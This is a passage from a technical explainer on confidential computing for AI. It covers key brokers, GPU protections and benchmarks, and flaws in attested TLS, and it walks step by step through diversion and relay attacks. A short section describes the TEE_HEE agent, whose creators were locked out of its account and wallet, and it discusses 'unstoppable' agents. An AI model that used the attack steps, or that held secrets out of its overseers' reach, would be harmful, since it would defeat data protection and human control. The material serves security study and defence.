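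Confidential AI found that a VM's launch measurement can be too coarse to determine which program should get the weight key. Its customers use Kubernetes, software that distributes packaged programs over a group of machines. The launch measurement covers the machine's base system but not the programs that Kubernetes starts later, so two different programs on one machine have the same attestation. A broker that checked only this measurement would give the key to either of them. It can't rely on the Kubernetes control software to distinguish them, because the operator controls that software. Confidential AI therefore ties the key to one exact program package and its start-up options. If the same package starts with different options, it gets the encrypted weights but no key.

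*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an attempt to standardise this exchange, the Weight Custody Manifest, which the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released as a developer preview in September 2026. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers in two public clouds. The 91 public tests, however, use made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU, so they show that the protocol's logic works but not that a particular machine is safe. Pogorelec also notes that a broker can't tell a genuine report from one that an attacker signed with a stolen attestation key.

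The standard lets developers withdraw access later. A broker can do this by refusing the next request, but it cannot erase a key it has already delivered to a running VM. How quickly withdrawal takes effect therefore depends on how often the approved software has to request the key again. Refusal also solves the problem with release 6, provided release 6 never stored its own sealed copy of the key. Once the developer removes that release's measurement from the policy, a reinstalled copy can't get the key from the broker.

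### Who guards the broker

A key broker may hold the keys to many models and customers' files. If it ran on an ordinary server, the server's administrator could read them all. Confidential AI therefore runs its broker in a confidential VM, so a developer can check the broker's attestation report before handing over a weight key. Like any other TEE, the broker loses keys sealed to one chip if that chip fails, so it needs copies in other TEEs or a backup that someone else holds.

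Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* (2026) describes an AI service that runs on Google's machines and holds its attested keys in a dedicated confidential VM, isolated from external inputs. If an attacker uses a malicious request to take over the software that reads it, they are still outside the VM that holds the keys.

Another option is to split a key so that no single party has it. In Shamir's secret sharing, a standard method, the secret is the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis, and each party gets one other point on the line. Suppose the secret is 42 and the random slope is 17, with all arithmetic modulo 97. Three parties receive 59, 76 and 93, the line's heights at positions 1, 2 and 3. The first and third can subtract 59 from 93 and divide by 2 to find the slope, 17, then subtract 17 from 59 to get 42. One party alone learns nothing about the secret, because a line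 through its point could cross the axis at any value. Real systems use much larger numbers and can require more than two parties to recover the key.

Signal, the messaging app, designed its key-recovery system SVR3 to spread a user's recovery secret over different makes of secure hardware in different clouds, so that a flaw in one vendor's chips would not be enough to reveal the secret. Chu and colleagues add that Signal changed how the servers agree on their shared state to prevent rollback, because an attacker who could reset the servers' count of PIN guesses would not need to break any of the chips.

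Splitting a weight key among several parties protects it in storage but not in use. A model server needs the whole key to decrypt the weights, so it has to combine the parties' shares in its TEE's memory, and a flaw in that one TEE exposes the key.

### Keys that stay with the user

Google's Private AI Compute runs its Gemini models on sensitive data from users' devices. The first version kept nothing after a session. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), the company gave a secret key to servers that passed attestation, and users' devices would communicate only with servers that could show they had it. Users therefore also had to trust Google's internal key store.

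In September 2026, Google announced a memory for its Private AI Compute service in Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026). According to *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026), Google stores each user's context in an encrypted database, and only the user's devices hold the keys. When the model needs the context, the device opens an encrypted channel to an enclave in Google's cloud. The enclave decrypts the data in isolated memory, answers the request, saves anything new and encrypts the database again. Google says the design could allow everyday uses such as resuming a conversation on another device, but these are not yet available as product features.

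Meta announced a similar arrangement for its AI glasses in the same week. According to *Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses* (Pogorelec, 2026), Meta encrypts stored data with a key from the user, whose device supplies the key only to a TEE it has verified. Meta also runs the storage and search software inside a TEE, because an outside database could reveal which memories a user looks up and when.

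When the keys are kept on users' devices, an attacker who breaks into an enclave can read only the data of people using it at the time. Everyone else's database stays encrypted. If a central broker held everyone's keys, a breach of the broker could expose all the databases at once. Google's claim that nobody else can read the data still depends on the enclave being secure during each request, because the data is decrypted there.

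This design also relies on the user's devices for recovery and for detecting rollback. A user who loses every device loses the memory too, unless there is a backup key. If Google's storage returned an old copy of the database, the assistant could recall something the user had deleted. A phone could detect this by storing the latest count or digest, but the user's phone, laptop and glasses would all need the same up-to-date value.

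### Agents that hold their own keys

A TEE can also keep a secret from the people who wrote its software. In October 2024, the AI company Nous Research and Teleport, a project connected with the cryptocurrency research group Flashbots, gave an AI agent named TEE_HEE its own X account and cryptocurrency wallet. Software in a TEE generated the account's new password and the wallet's private key, so the agent's creators could not post in its name or spend its money. They had programmed the TEE to return the account's login to them after seven days.

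The agent's independence was limited in other ways. X could still suspend the account, and whoever ran the machine could switch it off. If a wallet key exists only in one VM's memory, it disappears with the VM, along with access to the money. Keeping that access after the VM stops would require sealed storage or a key broker, and whoever sets a broker's policy could decide which software takes over the wallet.

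Other developers later built tools for running agents inside TEEs. By August 2026, Allen and colleagues, one of whom works with Teleport and Flashbots, were listing "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of combining AI with cryptocurrency. They consider it an open question which of these dangers are realistic. TEE_HEE showed that software can lock out its makers for a week, which falls far short of making an agent unstoppable.

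### When the random numbers aren't random

Keys that software generates inside a TEE depend on unpredictable numbers. An ordinary computer can gather these partly from the timing of disks and network traffic. In a confidential VM, the operator controls those devices, so the processor's own random-number instructions matter more.

One of these instructions, RDSEED, failed on AMD's Zen 5 processors. RDSEED supplies random values for seeding other generators, but AMD confirmed in a bulletin first published in October 2025 that it could return zero far too often while signalling success. Software that correctly checked the success signal would still have accepted the zeros. The flaw, CVE-2025-62626, affected the 16-bit and 32-bit forms of the instruction but not the 64-bit form.

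Suppose a program builds a 256-bit seed from eight 32-bit values. If two of them are zero, an attacker still has 192 unknown bits, too many to guess. If seven are zero, only about 34 billion seeds are possible, counting the eight positions the nonzero value could occupy, and an ordinary computer can try them all. A program that mixes in other sources of randomness is safer.

AMD listed new microcode for its main Zen 5 server chips on October 28, five days after the bulletin. For machines still without the fix, AMD recommended using the 64-bit form of RDSEED, hiding RDSEED from programs, or treating every zero as a failure and trying again. A hospital can require the new microcode in its attestation policy, but the update doesn't repair weak keys that programs have already generated and stored, so the developer also has to replace any long-lived keys from before the fix.

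Sardar and colleagues explain how the flaw could leave an attestation report valid even though the key it attests to was guessable. They caution that this doesn't show that anyone broke the separate generator inside AMD's security processor, or any particular encrypted connection. They describe a possible path through OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library that developers can configure to take its seed from RDSEED or a related instruction. They also list failures that need no hardware fault. For example, two VMs that start from the same saved state of a random-number generator and get no fresh randomness will generate the same "secret" key.

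## How does the protection reach the GPU, and what does it cost?

Once the hospital's records are in a confidential VM, they and the developer's weights still have to reach the GPU that runs the model. They get there over PCIe, the standard bus between a computer's processor and its add-on cards. The operator controls that bus and could connect an analyser to record everything that passes over it, as engineers often do when they test new chips.

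A VM can encrypt data before sending it to a disk or network card, and keep the key, because those devices only store or carry the data. A GPU has to compute on the data, so it needs the plaintext. But processors that support confidential VMs block devices from the VM's private memory by default, which keeps out genuine GPUs as well as malicious cards. NVIDIA therefore built a second protected area on the GPU and an encrypted path between it and the VM. The GPU's protection works only together with a confidential VM.

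### From reset to the first prompt

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) gives NVIDIA's own account of the start-up process. (The H100 and H200 are Hopper GPUs, and the B200 and B300 are Blackwell GPUs.) *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) adds details for the H100, pieced together from driver code, patents and experiments.

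1. The operator switches on confidential mode. The card can store the setting permanently, and it takes effect at the next reset.
2. The GPU boots. Its security processors run only firmware that carries NVIDIA's signature.
3. The GPU sets aside most of its memory as a *compute protected region* and closes a firewall that stops the host from reading that region over the bus.
4. NVIDIA's driver inside the confidential VM carries out a Diffie–Hellman key exchange with the GPU's firmware. Both sides derive session keys from the shared secret. On an H100 there are 44, with different keys for different parts of the GPU and directions of travel.
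5. A verifier checks the GPU's attestation report. Programs can use the GPU only after this check succeeds.
6. When the VM shuts down, the GPU deletes the session keys and wipes its memory.

After that, data travels through a *staging buffer*, unprotected memory that both the VM and the GPU can reach. NVIDIA calls it a bounce buffer. To send a prompt, software in the VM encrypts it in private memory and copies the ciphertext to the buffer. The GPU fetches the ciphertext, checks it and decrypts it into the protected region. Answers return by the reverse process, so an operator who reads the buffer finds only ciphertext.

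The cipher, AES-GCM, also attaches a tag to each message. The tag is a keyed checksum, like the one Intel's TDX module puts on its reports, and it lets the GPU reject any message the operator has altered. To stop replays, each end keeps its own count of messages and uses that count in the encryption. If the operator records message 41 and sends it again in place of message 58, the GPU decrypts it as number 58 and the tag check fails. The count also makes two identical prompts look different on the bus.

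### Inside the GPU's memory

Unlike a confidential VM's memory modules, which hold ciphertext, the H100's own memory holds plaintext and relies on access control. The firewall blocks the host, and the GPU confines its computing units to the protected region. The memory chips sit in the same package as the processor, so an attacker would have to open the package to tap them. Gu and colleagues exclude such attacks from their threat model because they are difficult and would probably destroy the chip.

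They also tested part of the firewall by acting as a hostile operator and reading every four-byte field in the 16-megabyte area through which a host normally controls an H100. With confidential mode on, 99.78% of the fields returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values. NVIDIA has published little about what these fields do, and Gu and colleagues want the company to explain why the fields have to stay readable.

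Public documents are less clear about Blackwell. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) write that data stays encrypted in GPU memory, but their list of what the system encrypts covers only PCIe transfers, the command channel and the links between GPUs. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention keys for GPU memory but also describe data being decrypted when it enters the GPU. It is safer to assume that Blackwell, like the H100, protects its memory only with access control. NVIDIA has announced encryption on every bus for Blackwell's successor, Vera Rubin, but that isn't a promise to encrypt the memory itself.

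### How a GPU proves its identity

NVIDIA burns a unique private key into each GPU during manufacture. At start-up, the GPU derives an attestation key from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware, then uses the burned-in key to sign the attestation key's certificate. Five certificates link the attestation key to NVIDIA's root. The verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It also checks with an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked.

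The verifier then sends the GPU a nonce and receives a signed report with 64 measurement records covering firmware and configuration. The report also identifies the driver and firmware versions. For each version, NVIDIA publishes a signed file of reference values, which the verifier downloads and compares with the report.

The verifier can run inside the confidential VM, or the VM can send the evidence to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service. This choice matters less than it does for the processor's report, because even a local verifier gets its reference values and revocation data from NVIDIA.

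### Why the two reports belong together

The GPU's report doesn't cover the model or the program that runs on the GPU. The confidential VM supplies both, and only the processor's report identifies the VM's software. The processor's report contains nothing about the GPU. A dishonest operator could show the hospital a genuine report from a confidential VM and another from a GPU in a different machine, then process the records on an unprotected GPU.

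A shared nonce shows that both reports were produced for the same request, but not that the two chips are connected. The hospital relies on the measured software in the VM to ensure that. If the approved release requests the report from the GPU it shares session keys with, and sends no data until the check passes, the operator gains nothing by substituting a report from another GPU. This assumes that nobody has forged either report.

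The VM has full authority to configure the GPU, so Gu and colleagues warn that any compromise of the VM also undermines the GPU's protection. A flaw in Intel's or AMD's technology can therefore expose data even on a GPU that has no flaw.

Checking both reports in one place is called composite attestation. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, the company's attestation service examines the GPU's report and the processor's measurements together before the VM receives any keys. In *ENCLAVEX*, Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) built a service that does the same for Intel TDX and an H200. Attesting the VM and the GPU took an average of 1.16 seconds over 100 runs. But they used a pre-production machine and had to skip Intel's check of the quote and some of the GPU's measurements, so a complete check may take longer. A service normally runs attestation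 once, at start-up, so it doesn't delay individual prompts.

### What outsiders could establish

NVIDIA has published the source code of its kernel drivers, but the main software library and much of the firmware are closed. For *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, Gu and colleagues recorded what the open drivers sent to an H100, intercepted calls from the closed library and inspected the staging buffers from the host. It remained uncertain which of the chip's security processors handles attestation, because NVIDIA named one in a talk and another in its patents.

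Researchers have identified six routes by which data moves between the VM and the GPU. On the route for management commands, the driver encrypts the commands but leaves the queue's bookkeeping in plaintext. A hostile operator can watch when commands arrive and may be able to reorder, repeat or drop some by changing the queue's pointers. On the route that wipes freed memory, the operator can read the commands but can't alter them, because they are signed. It can also tamper with the signal that reports completion. On another route, the timing of transfers reveals roughly how much data is moving.

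None of these experiments recovered a prompt or a weight. But prompts, weights and the programs that process them travel mainly by the sixth route, through CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running software on its GPUs. CUDA's main components are closed-source, so Gu and colleagues marked its confidentiality and integrity as unknown. They could see which session keys CUDA requested and used them to reason about what it should encrypt.

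While measuring speed on Blackwell, Asad and Grunseid later counted 17,505 calls to a decryption function as 8.25 gibibytes moved from the GPU to the VM. The calls covered 8.44 gibibytes in total, so bulk data seems to pass through the cipher. The count doesn't show whether CUDA also protects all the smaller items, such as the arguments that tell a GPU program where its data is. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the exposed bookkeeping.

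### From one GPU to a rack

Large models don't fit on one GPU. When several GPUs each run part of a model, they use NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs, to exchange intermediate results derived from the user's prompt.

| Generation and mode | GPUs covered | Processor to GPU | GPU to GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single GPU | 1 | Encrypted | Not used |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | 8 | Encrypted | Unencrypted |
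| Blackwell | Up to 8 | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Encrypted | Encrypted |

NVIDIA left NVLink unencrypted in Hopper's eight-GPU mode to improve performance. It also extended attestation to the switches that connect the GPUs. One confidential VM gets all eight GPUs and all four switches, so no other customer's software shares the links. Someone who physically tapped the links could still read the traffic. Blackwell prevents this by encrypting NVLink.

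NVIDIA announced Vera Rubin NVL72 in January 2026. According to VentureBeat, NVIDIA says the system encrypts every bus across its 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and NVLink network, which would make it the first to offer confidential computing across a whole rack. The performance measurements below come from the two earlier generations.

A second change would remove the staging buffers. An industry protocol called TDISP lets a confidential VM give a checked device access to its private memory, while hardware encrypts traffic on the bus. The processor, the GPU and any switch between them must all support this. Nertney and Mandakolathur presented TDISP in August 2025 as a future option for Blackwell. In 2026, Schambach and colleagues wrote that NVIDIA's confidential GPUs did not yet support it, and Asad and Grunseid still had to use staging buffers.

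### The 2026 benchmarks

In an early H100 benchmark, Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured an overhead below 7% for an eight-billion-parameter model. Newer results range from no measurable loss to a loss of more than a third. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested a rented Google Cloud machine in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. Asad and Grunseid used their own pairs of runs on a server with eight B200s. They work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company that, like NVIDIA, has an interest in a low figure.

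| Source | Hardware | Model and load | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests per second | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests per second | 17.5% |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200 | Llama-3.1-8B, batches of 1 to 64 | Reported overhead of 62.8%, falling to 35.0% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard software, 64 requests at once | 38.9% |
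| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, modified software, 1 to 32 requests at once | None measurable |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 32 requests at once | About 3% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B, 4 to 256 requests at once | 1.0% to 7.5% |

Wang and colleagues report throughput drops of 17.7% and 21.1%, but they divide the difference by the slower, confidential speed. The table gives the loss relative to ordinary mode. Schambach and colleagues may also have divided by the slower speed. Their lowest throughput overhead is 35.0% and their lowest increase in time between tokens is 35.2%, and these figures are consistent only if the slower run is the base for throughput. In that case, the throughput loss relative to ordinary mode would fall from about 39% to 26%.

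Wang and colleagues also found that confidential mode increased the average wait for the first token by 21.8% for Mistral, from 280 to 341 seconds, and by 27.8% for Qwen. In a separate test, the same server never completed more than about 1.5 Mistral requests per second, so with requests arriving at ten per second, most of the wait was probably spent in a queue. A user of a lightly loaded service shouldn't expect the same increase.

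The separate test kept a fixed number of requests in progress. Qwen levelled off at 0.84 requests per second in confidential mode and 1.01 in ordinary mode, and it reached its limit with fewer requests in progress. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15% to 25% extra capacity as a starting point.

NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance with the protection on. In its own table, the loss averaged just under 4% and was 2% or less in only two of the 14 combinations of load and prompt length. The average loss is still small, but 4% is a better planning figure for buyers than 2%.

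### Where the time goes

Asad and Grunseid found that arithmetic on the GPU runs at almost the same speed with confidential mode on or off. Confidential mode slows communication. With one GPU, most of the slowdown comes from the number of separate commands the processor sends, and little of it depends on how many bytes they carry.

A model generates text in steps, each producing one token for every request in the batch. During a step, the processor sends the GPU a series of commands. Sending one command took 3.45 microseconds in ordinary mode but 15.7 in confidential mode, because the command then has to cross an encrypted channel.

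One of their tests ran Qwen3.5-9B on a B200 with eight requests at a time, using vLLM, a common program for serving models:

- In ordinary mode, it produced 1,772 tokens per second. Each step yields eight tokens, so a step took 8 ÷ 1,772 seconds, or 4.51 milliseconds.
- In confidential mode, it produced 1,179 tokens per second, so a step took 6.79 milliseconds.
- The difference is 2.28 milliseconds. Asad and Grunseid put the number of commands at about 185 per step, and 185 × 12.25 microseconds is 2.27 milliseconds.

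Here the extra 2.28 milliseconds is half the length of an ordinary step. The percentage overhead shrinks as the GPU does more work for each exchange with the processor. With a larger batch, for example, the GPU does more arithmetic per step but receives about the same number of commands. If an ordinary step took 15 milliseconds, the same 2.28 milliseconds would add only 15%.

The rule is approximate. In a synthetic test with 181 commands per step, it predicts about 2.2 extra milliseconds, but the measured increase was 3.7. Asad and Grunseid describe 12 microseconds per command as a minimum, and they measured about 31 on a machine with eight confidential GPUs.

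Software can avoid most of these delays by using a CUDA graph, a recorded sequence of commands that the GPU replays after a single instruction. In the synthetic test, this cut the duration of a confidential step from 2.41 times that of an ordinary step to 1.04 times.

A second software problem explains the 38.9% loss in the table. Normally, the GPU starts the next step while the processor is still copying out the previous token. In confidential mode, the standard serving software waited for each copy to finish, so the GPU sat idle. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate worker. This and related changes cut the single-GPU loss to below 1% in most tests. Similar delays may account for much of the loss in the H100 and H200 tests, which also used a single GPU, but Wang and colleagues did not profile the causes.

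The volume of data matters when a service starts. Encrypted copying from the processor to a B200 ran at about 10 gigabytes per second in one of Asad and Grunseid's tests and 3.5 in another, compared with 51.6 in ordinary mode. At those speeds, loading 70 gigabytes of weights would take 7 to 20 seconds instead of about 1.4. Adding processor threads doesn't help, because the encryption for each GPU runs on one core at a time. The weights stay on the GPU once loaded, so this delay happens only once, unless the service keeps part of the model in the processor's memory and has to keep streaming it over.

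### Several GPUs

With several GPUs, NVLink encryption adds overhead that software can't remove. On four B200s, the rate of a common operation that combines results from all the GPUs fell from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second, and the delay for a small write rose from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. The total overhead depends on how much the GPUs communicate. They exchange a great deal of data while processing a prompt and much less for each token of the answer.

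Asad and Grunseid varied the answer length for MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs, with 1,024-token prompts. The loss was 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens and 1.1% for answers of 2,048. They repeated the 2,048-token test in two further sessions and got 3.6% and 2.8%, so about 3% is a better estimate for that length. The hospital turns long records into short summaries, so its loss is at the high end of this range.

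The developer can reduce the performance loss by dividing the model differently among the GPUs. In *tensor parallelism*, the GPUs split the work within each layer and have to combine their results for every layer. With part of MiniMax-M2.7 divided this way, the loss grew from 9.0% for prompts of about 4,000 tokens to 14.5% for 32,000. Qwen3.5-397B ran without tensor parallelism, and its loss fell from 11.1% to 1.9% over the same range. The two tests used different models and numbers of GPUs, so only the directions of the trends can be compared. Using fewer GPUs can also help. On four GPUs, MiniMax-M2.7 lost 1.5% and produced 94% as many tokens per second as on eight.

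The protection slows training more than it slows answering prompts, because GPUs exchange results constantly during training. With the protection on, eight-GPU training steps took 11% to 13% longer in a common 16-bit number format and 24% longer in an 8-bit one. The 8-bit format normally speeds up the arithmetic, so communication makes up a larger share of each step.

### Lost features and harder debugging

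Confidential mode disables the GPU's performance counters because an attacker could use them to infer what a program is doing. As a result, developers lose the usual tools for finding out why a program is slow. NVIDIA offers a separate development mode that keeps the encryption but unlocks the counters. A hospital's policy should reject a GPU in that mode, because an attacker could use the unlocked counters to infer what the hospital's programs are doing.

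Timers are also restricted, and some can return negative durations. This affects speed as well as debugging, because serving software often times several versions of a routine and keeps the fastest. It may keep a slow one if the timers are unreliable. Asad and Grunseid had to switch their software to a different clock.

Some fast paths for data don't work in confidential mode either. Network cards can't exchange data directly with GPU memory, so traffic between machines has to pass through the processor's encrypted buffers. Large AI services often read prompts on one group of machines and generate answers on another, which requires moving a lot of data quickly between them. Asad and Grunseid expect confidential mode to make this transfer harder but did not measure it. The switches between GPUs also can't send one message to many GPUs at once.

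Operators give up some control over their hardware. Remote-management tools can normally inspect a GPU in detail, but in confidential mode they can check little more than the card's general health. Hopper's eight-GPU mode also commits the whole server to one customer's VM. On a B200, confidential mode reserves 700 megabytes of the roughly 183 gigabytes of memory and doesn't increase power draw. In some tests power draw fell, because the GPU spent more time waiting.

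## How does a user know that the attested machine is the one at the other end of the connection?

The hospital can now check both the processor and the GPU, but it still has to send its records over a network that the operator may control. A valid attestation report and a valid encrypted connection can belong to two different machines. An attacker could pass the hospital a genuine report from a TEE while the connection ends on an ordinary server. The attacker would read each record there and forward it to the real service. The summaries would come back as usual, so the hospital would have no reason to suspect anything.

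The hospital can prevent this by encrypting its records to a public key whose hash is in the report, as long as the private key never leaves the VM. But most internet services already use TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser, and developers want to keep it. *Attested TLS* adds attestation to a TLS connection, but several companies have implemented it in ways that attackers can bypass.

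### How TLS 1.3 agrees on its keys

TLS 1.3, the current version, opens a connection with an exchange of messages called a handshake:

1. The hospital sends a random nonce and its Diffie–Hellman value, gˣ.
2. The server replies with its own value, gʸ. Both sides calculate the shared secret gˣʸ and mix it with a hash of these two messages to derive the *handshake keys*, which encrypt the rest of the handshake.
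3. The server sends its certificate and signs the exchange so far with the certificate's private key. It then sends a "Finished" message, a keyed checksum of the handshake.
4. Both sides derive the *application keys* from the shared secret and a hash of every message up to the server's Finished. The hospital sends its own Finished message and then encrypts its records with these keys.

The server has two private values. The exponent y is new for each connection, and anyone who learns it can work out that connection's keys. The certificate's private key usually stays in use much longer and only proves who the server is. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* that someone who steals the certificate key can impersonate the server on new connections but can't decrypt connections to the real server.

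### Attestation before, during or after the handshake

*Formal Analysis of Attested TLS* (Sardar, 2026) sorts the designs by when the TEE signs its evidence. In Intel's RA-TLS, the TEE signs before the handshake. It generates a key pair, obtains a report that covers the public key and sends the report in place of an ordinary certificate. The report can't include a nonce from the hospital, because the hospital hasn't connected yet.

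In *intra-handshake* attestation, the hospital sends a nonce in its first message and the TEE returns a fresh report before the handshake ends. In *post-handshake* attestation, the two sides complete an ordinary handshake and the TEE then sends its report over the encrypted connection.

| Timing | What has to change | Attacks known in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Certificate authorities and the software above TLS | Replay, diversion |
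| During | TLS itself and the software above it | Diversion, relay |
| After | Only the software above TLS | None |

### The diversion attack

An ordinary certificate contains a name that an authority has checked. RA-TLS and an early IETF proposal used the attestation report instead, so the hospital learned what software the server ran but not whose server it was. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura found in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (AsiaCCS 2026) that an attacker could redirect such a connection to any server that ran the same software in a TEE.

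If the other TEE is sound, the records still reach approved software, though perhaps in a country the hospital didn't choose. The damage is much greater if an attacker has broken even one machine. Sardar (2025) describes a case of this kind, which would go as follows for the hospital:

1. The attacker extracts the attestation key from machine B, which could be a server the attacker bought.
2. The hospital connects to the developer's service on machine A, and the operator diverts the connection to B.
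3. The attacker generates a key pair on B and forges a report with the approved measurement, the hospital's nonce and a hash of the new public key. The stolen attestation key signs it.
4. The hospital checks the signature, the nonce, the measurement and the key. Everything passes, and the records go to B.

Because the hospital never checked the server's identity, one compromised TEE could undermine every connection of this type until the vendor revokes that TEE's key. The hospital can require an ordinary certificate in the developer's name as well as the attestation report, so that an attacker has to defeat both. Gu, Chen and colleagues warn that this works only if the two checks use different keys. Several designs use one private key for both, so whoever steals it passes both checks.

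### The relay attack

In a relay attack, the report is genuine and comes from the right machine. The simplest version works when the report contains the hospital's nonce but nothing about the server's keys:

1. The hospital sends its first message, including the nonce, but the attacker intercepts it.
2. The attacker opens a separate connection to the real TEE and sends the same nonce.
3. The TEE returns a genuine report containing that nonce.
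4. The attacker completes the hospital's handshake with its own Diffie–Hellman value and hands over the report.

The attacker doesn't need to steal anything, because the hospital's nonce check passes and nothing ties the report to the keys that will encrypt the records.

This version of the attack fails if the report also includes the server's public key, because the attacker can't sign the hospital's handshake with the matching private key. The attack works again if the private key leaks, because the attacker can then pick its own exponent, sign the handshake with the stolen key and present a report that matches that key.

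As a small example, take g = 5 and arithmetic modulo 23. The hospital picks 7, the TEE picks 9 and the attacker uses 3 on both connections. The hospital and the attacker then share the secret 14, while the attacker and the TEE share 20. If the report is tied to the TEE's secret, the hospital can detect the attacker by comparing 20 with its own 14. It can't do this if the report is tied to a nonce and a public key, because those are the same on both connections.

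### The formal analysis

*Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026) examines this problem systematically with ProVerif, a program that searches a model of a protocol for sequences of messages that would let an attacker break a stated security goal. ProVerif treats the cryptography as perfect, so any attack it finds comes from how the protocol combines the cryptographic operations. The paper passed peer review for ESORICS 2026, a security conference.

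They tested seven values that a TEE could place in its report's 64-byte field. Four were single items: the nonce that TLS already sends, a separate attestation nonce, the server's public key, and the "early exporter", a value derived from the client's first message. The other three combined the attestation nonce with the exporter, with the public key, or with both.

Each goal in the model has the same form. If the client accepts a report in a session with key k, and the server issued that report in a session with key k′, then k must equal k′. The goals differ in which key they refer to:

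- Level 1 is the shared secret gˣʸ.
- Level 2 is the client's handshake key.
- Level 3 is the client's application key, which protects the hospital's records.

A value that meets one level also meets every level below it. None of the seven values reached level 3. In *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, a message to the IETF in March, Sardar reported that none reached even level 1. None of them contains a secret that only the two ends share. In the modelled connections, anyone who sees the client's first message can calculate the early exporter, although it looks like such a secret.

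In every intra-handshake design, the server sends its report before its Finished message. The application keys depend on all messages up to and including Finished, so the report can't include a value derived from those keys. Sardar and colleagues propose a fix that changes the server's signature message, but it reaches only level 2.

The ESORICS model starts from a version of the protocol in which the diversion attack was already fixed, so the relay attack is a separate problem. It covers connections in which only the server authenticates itself. The model is strong evidence about the protocol, and Sardar and colleagues report that other IETF participants reproduced the results, some by building their own models. It doesn't show that anyone has extracted a key from a running service. Sardar and colleagues have withheld their exploit code.

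### What the attacker needs first

The public record of the flaw, OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), rates its severity at 7.5 out of 10 on the standard CVSS scale. It lists only one affected product, versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a confidential-computing system for AI. To exploit the flaw, an attacker must first extract the TLS private key from the TEE through physical access, side channels or a *transient-execution attack*, which exploits traces left by instructions that a processor starts and then abandons. The rating therefore assumes local access and high attack complexity.

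An attacker can get the key in other ways. Someone outside the TEE may have a copy because they supplied it when the service started, or a bug in the service may leak it. If the VM generated the key from poor random numbers, the attacker may be able to predict it without access to the machine.

Participants debated this premise at a March 2026 meeting of the IETF's working group on attested TLS. According to the IETF's *SEAT Working Group meeting*, Ionuț Mihalcea, who co-wrote a competing proposal, objected that a different key might leak and asked why the analysis considered only this one. Sardar replied that this was the case in which the attack exists. Markus Rudy of Edgeless Systems cited Diffie–Hellman as a counterexample to the idea that all security is lost once private keys leak.

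Mihalcea's objection is partly right, because an attacker who can read the VM's memory at any time can copy the records directly and has little need for a relay. The relay is useful to an attacker who obtains a key once, and its usefulness depends on how long that key stays in use. Cocos AI generated a new key for each connection, so the attacker would have had to extract it during the handshake. If a service kept the same key for weeks, a single leak would leave it exposed until the key was replaced.

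Sardar and colleagues compare the 7.5 with scores of 2.5 to 5.9 for recent attacks on the chips and their firmware, and conclude that attested TLS is currently one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is somewhat misleading, because an attacker may need one of those chip attacks to get the key. They also note that Heartbleed, a TLS bug, scored 7.5, but anyone on the internet could exploit Heartbleed without first stealing a key.

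### How the vendors responded

The developers of Cocos AI accepted the finding in February 2026. In *TLS and TEEs*, Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina called key extraction "the critical assumption" and argued that the system was secure as long as the key stayed in the TEE. They also conceded that a careful design shouldn't depend on that alone.

By September, the main implementations stood as follows:

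| Implementation | Response | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Published an advisory in March | Version 0.9.0 ties the report to a session secret |
| Confidential Computing Consortium's sample code | The project declared it vulnerable in July | Archived |
| Privasys | Published seven advisories | Moved to post-handshake attestation |
| Edgeless Systems' Contrast | Published an advisory on relay attacks in July | Still vulnerable, according to Sardar and colleagues |
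| Meta's Private Processing | Changed the value in its report | Still vulnerable, according to Sardar and colleagues |

Private Processing, Meta's system for running AI features on WhatsApp messages, originally put only the TLS nonce in its attestation report. The security firm Trail of Bits had reviewed the system without finding the relay attack, but it hadn't used formal methods. Meta's updated specification combines an attestation nonce with the server's public key, as Contrast does. That should stop the version of the attack that needs no stolen key. The system is still vulnerable if a key leaks, but that is a much narrower problem than it had in March.

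Sardar and colleagues' September list contains 14 published entries for intra-handshake attestation, with scores up to the critical range. These cover fewer than 14 distinct flaws, because three entries record the original Cocos AI flaw in different databases and most of the Privasys entries describe the same mistake in different pieces of software. A critical advisory for Contrast concerns policies that fail to detect some substituted software images, rather than the connection. One of two critical Cocos AI advisories from August is more relevant because it describes a client that, on AMD machines, could accept a report whose 64-byte field was empty or missing. The client would then skip the comparison that even a sound protocol relies on.

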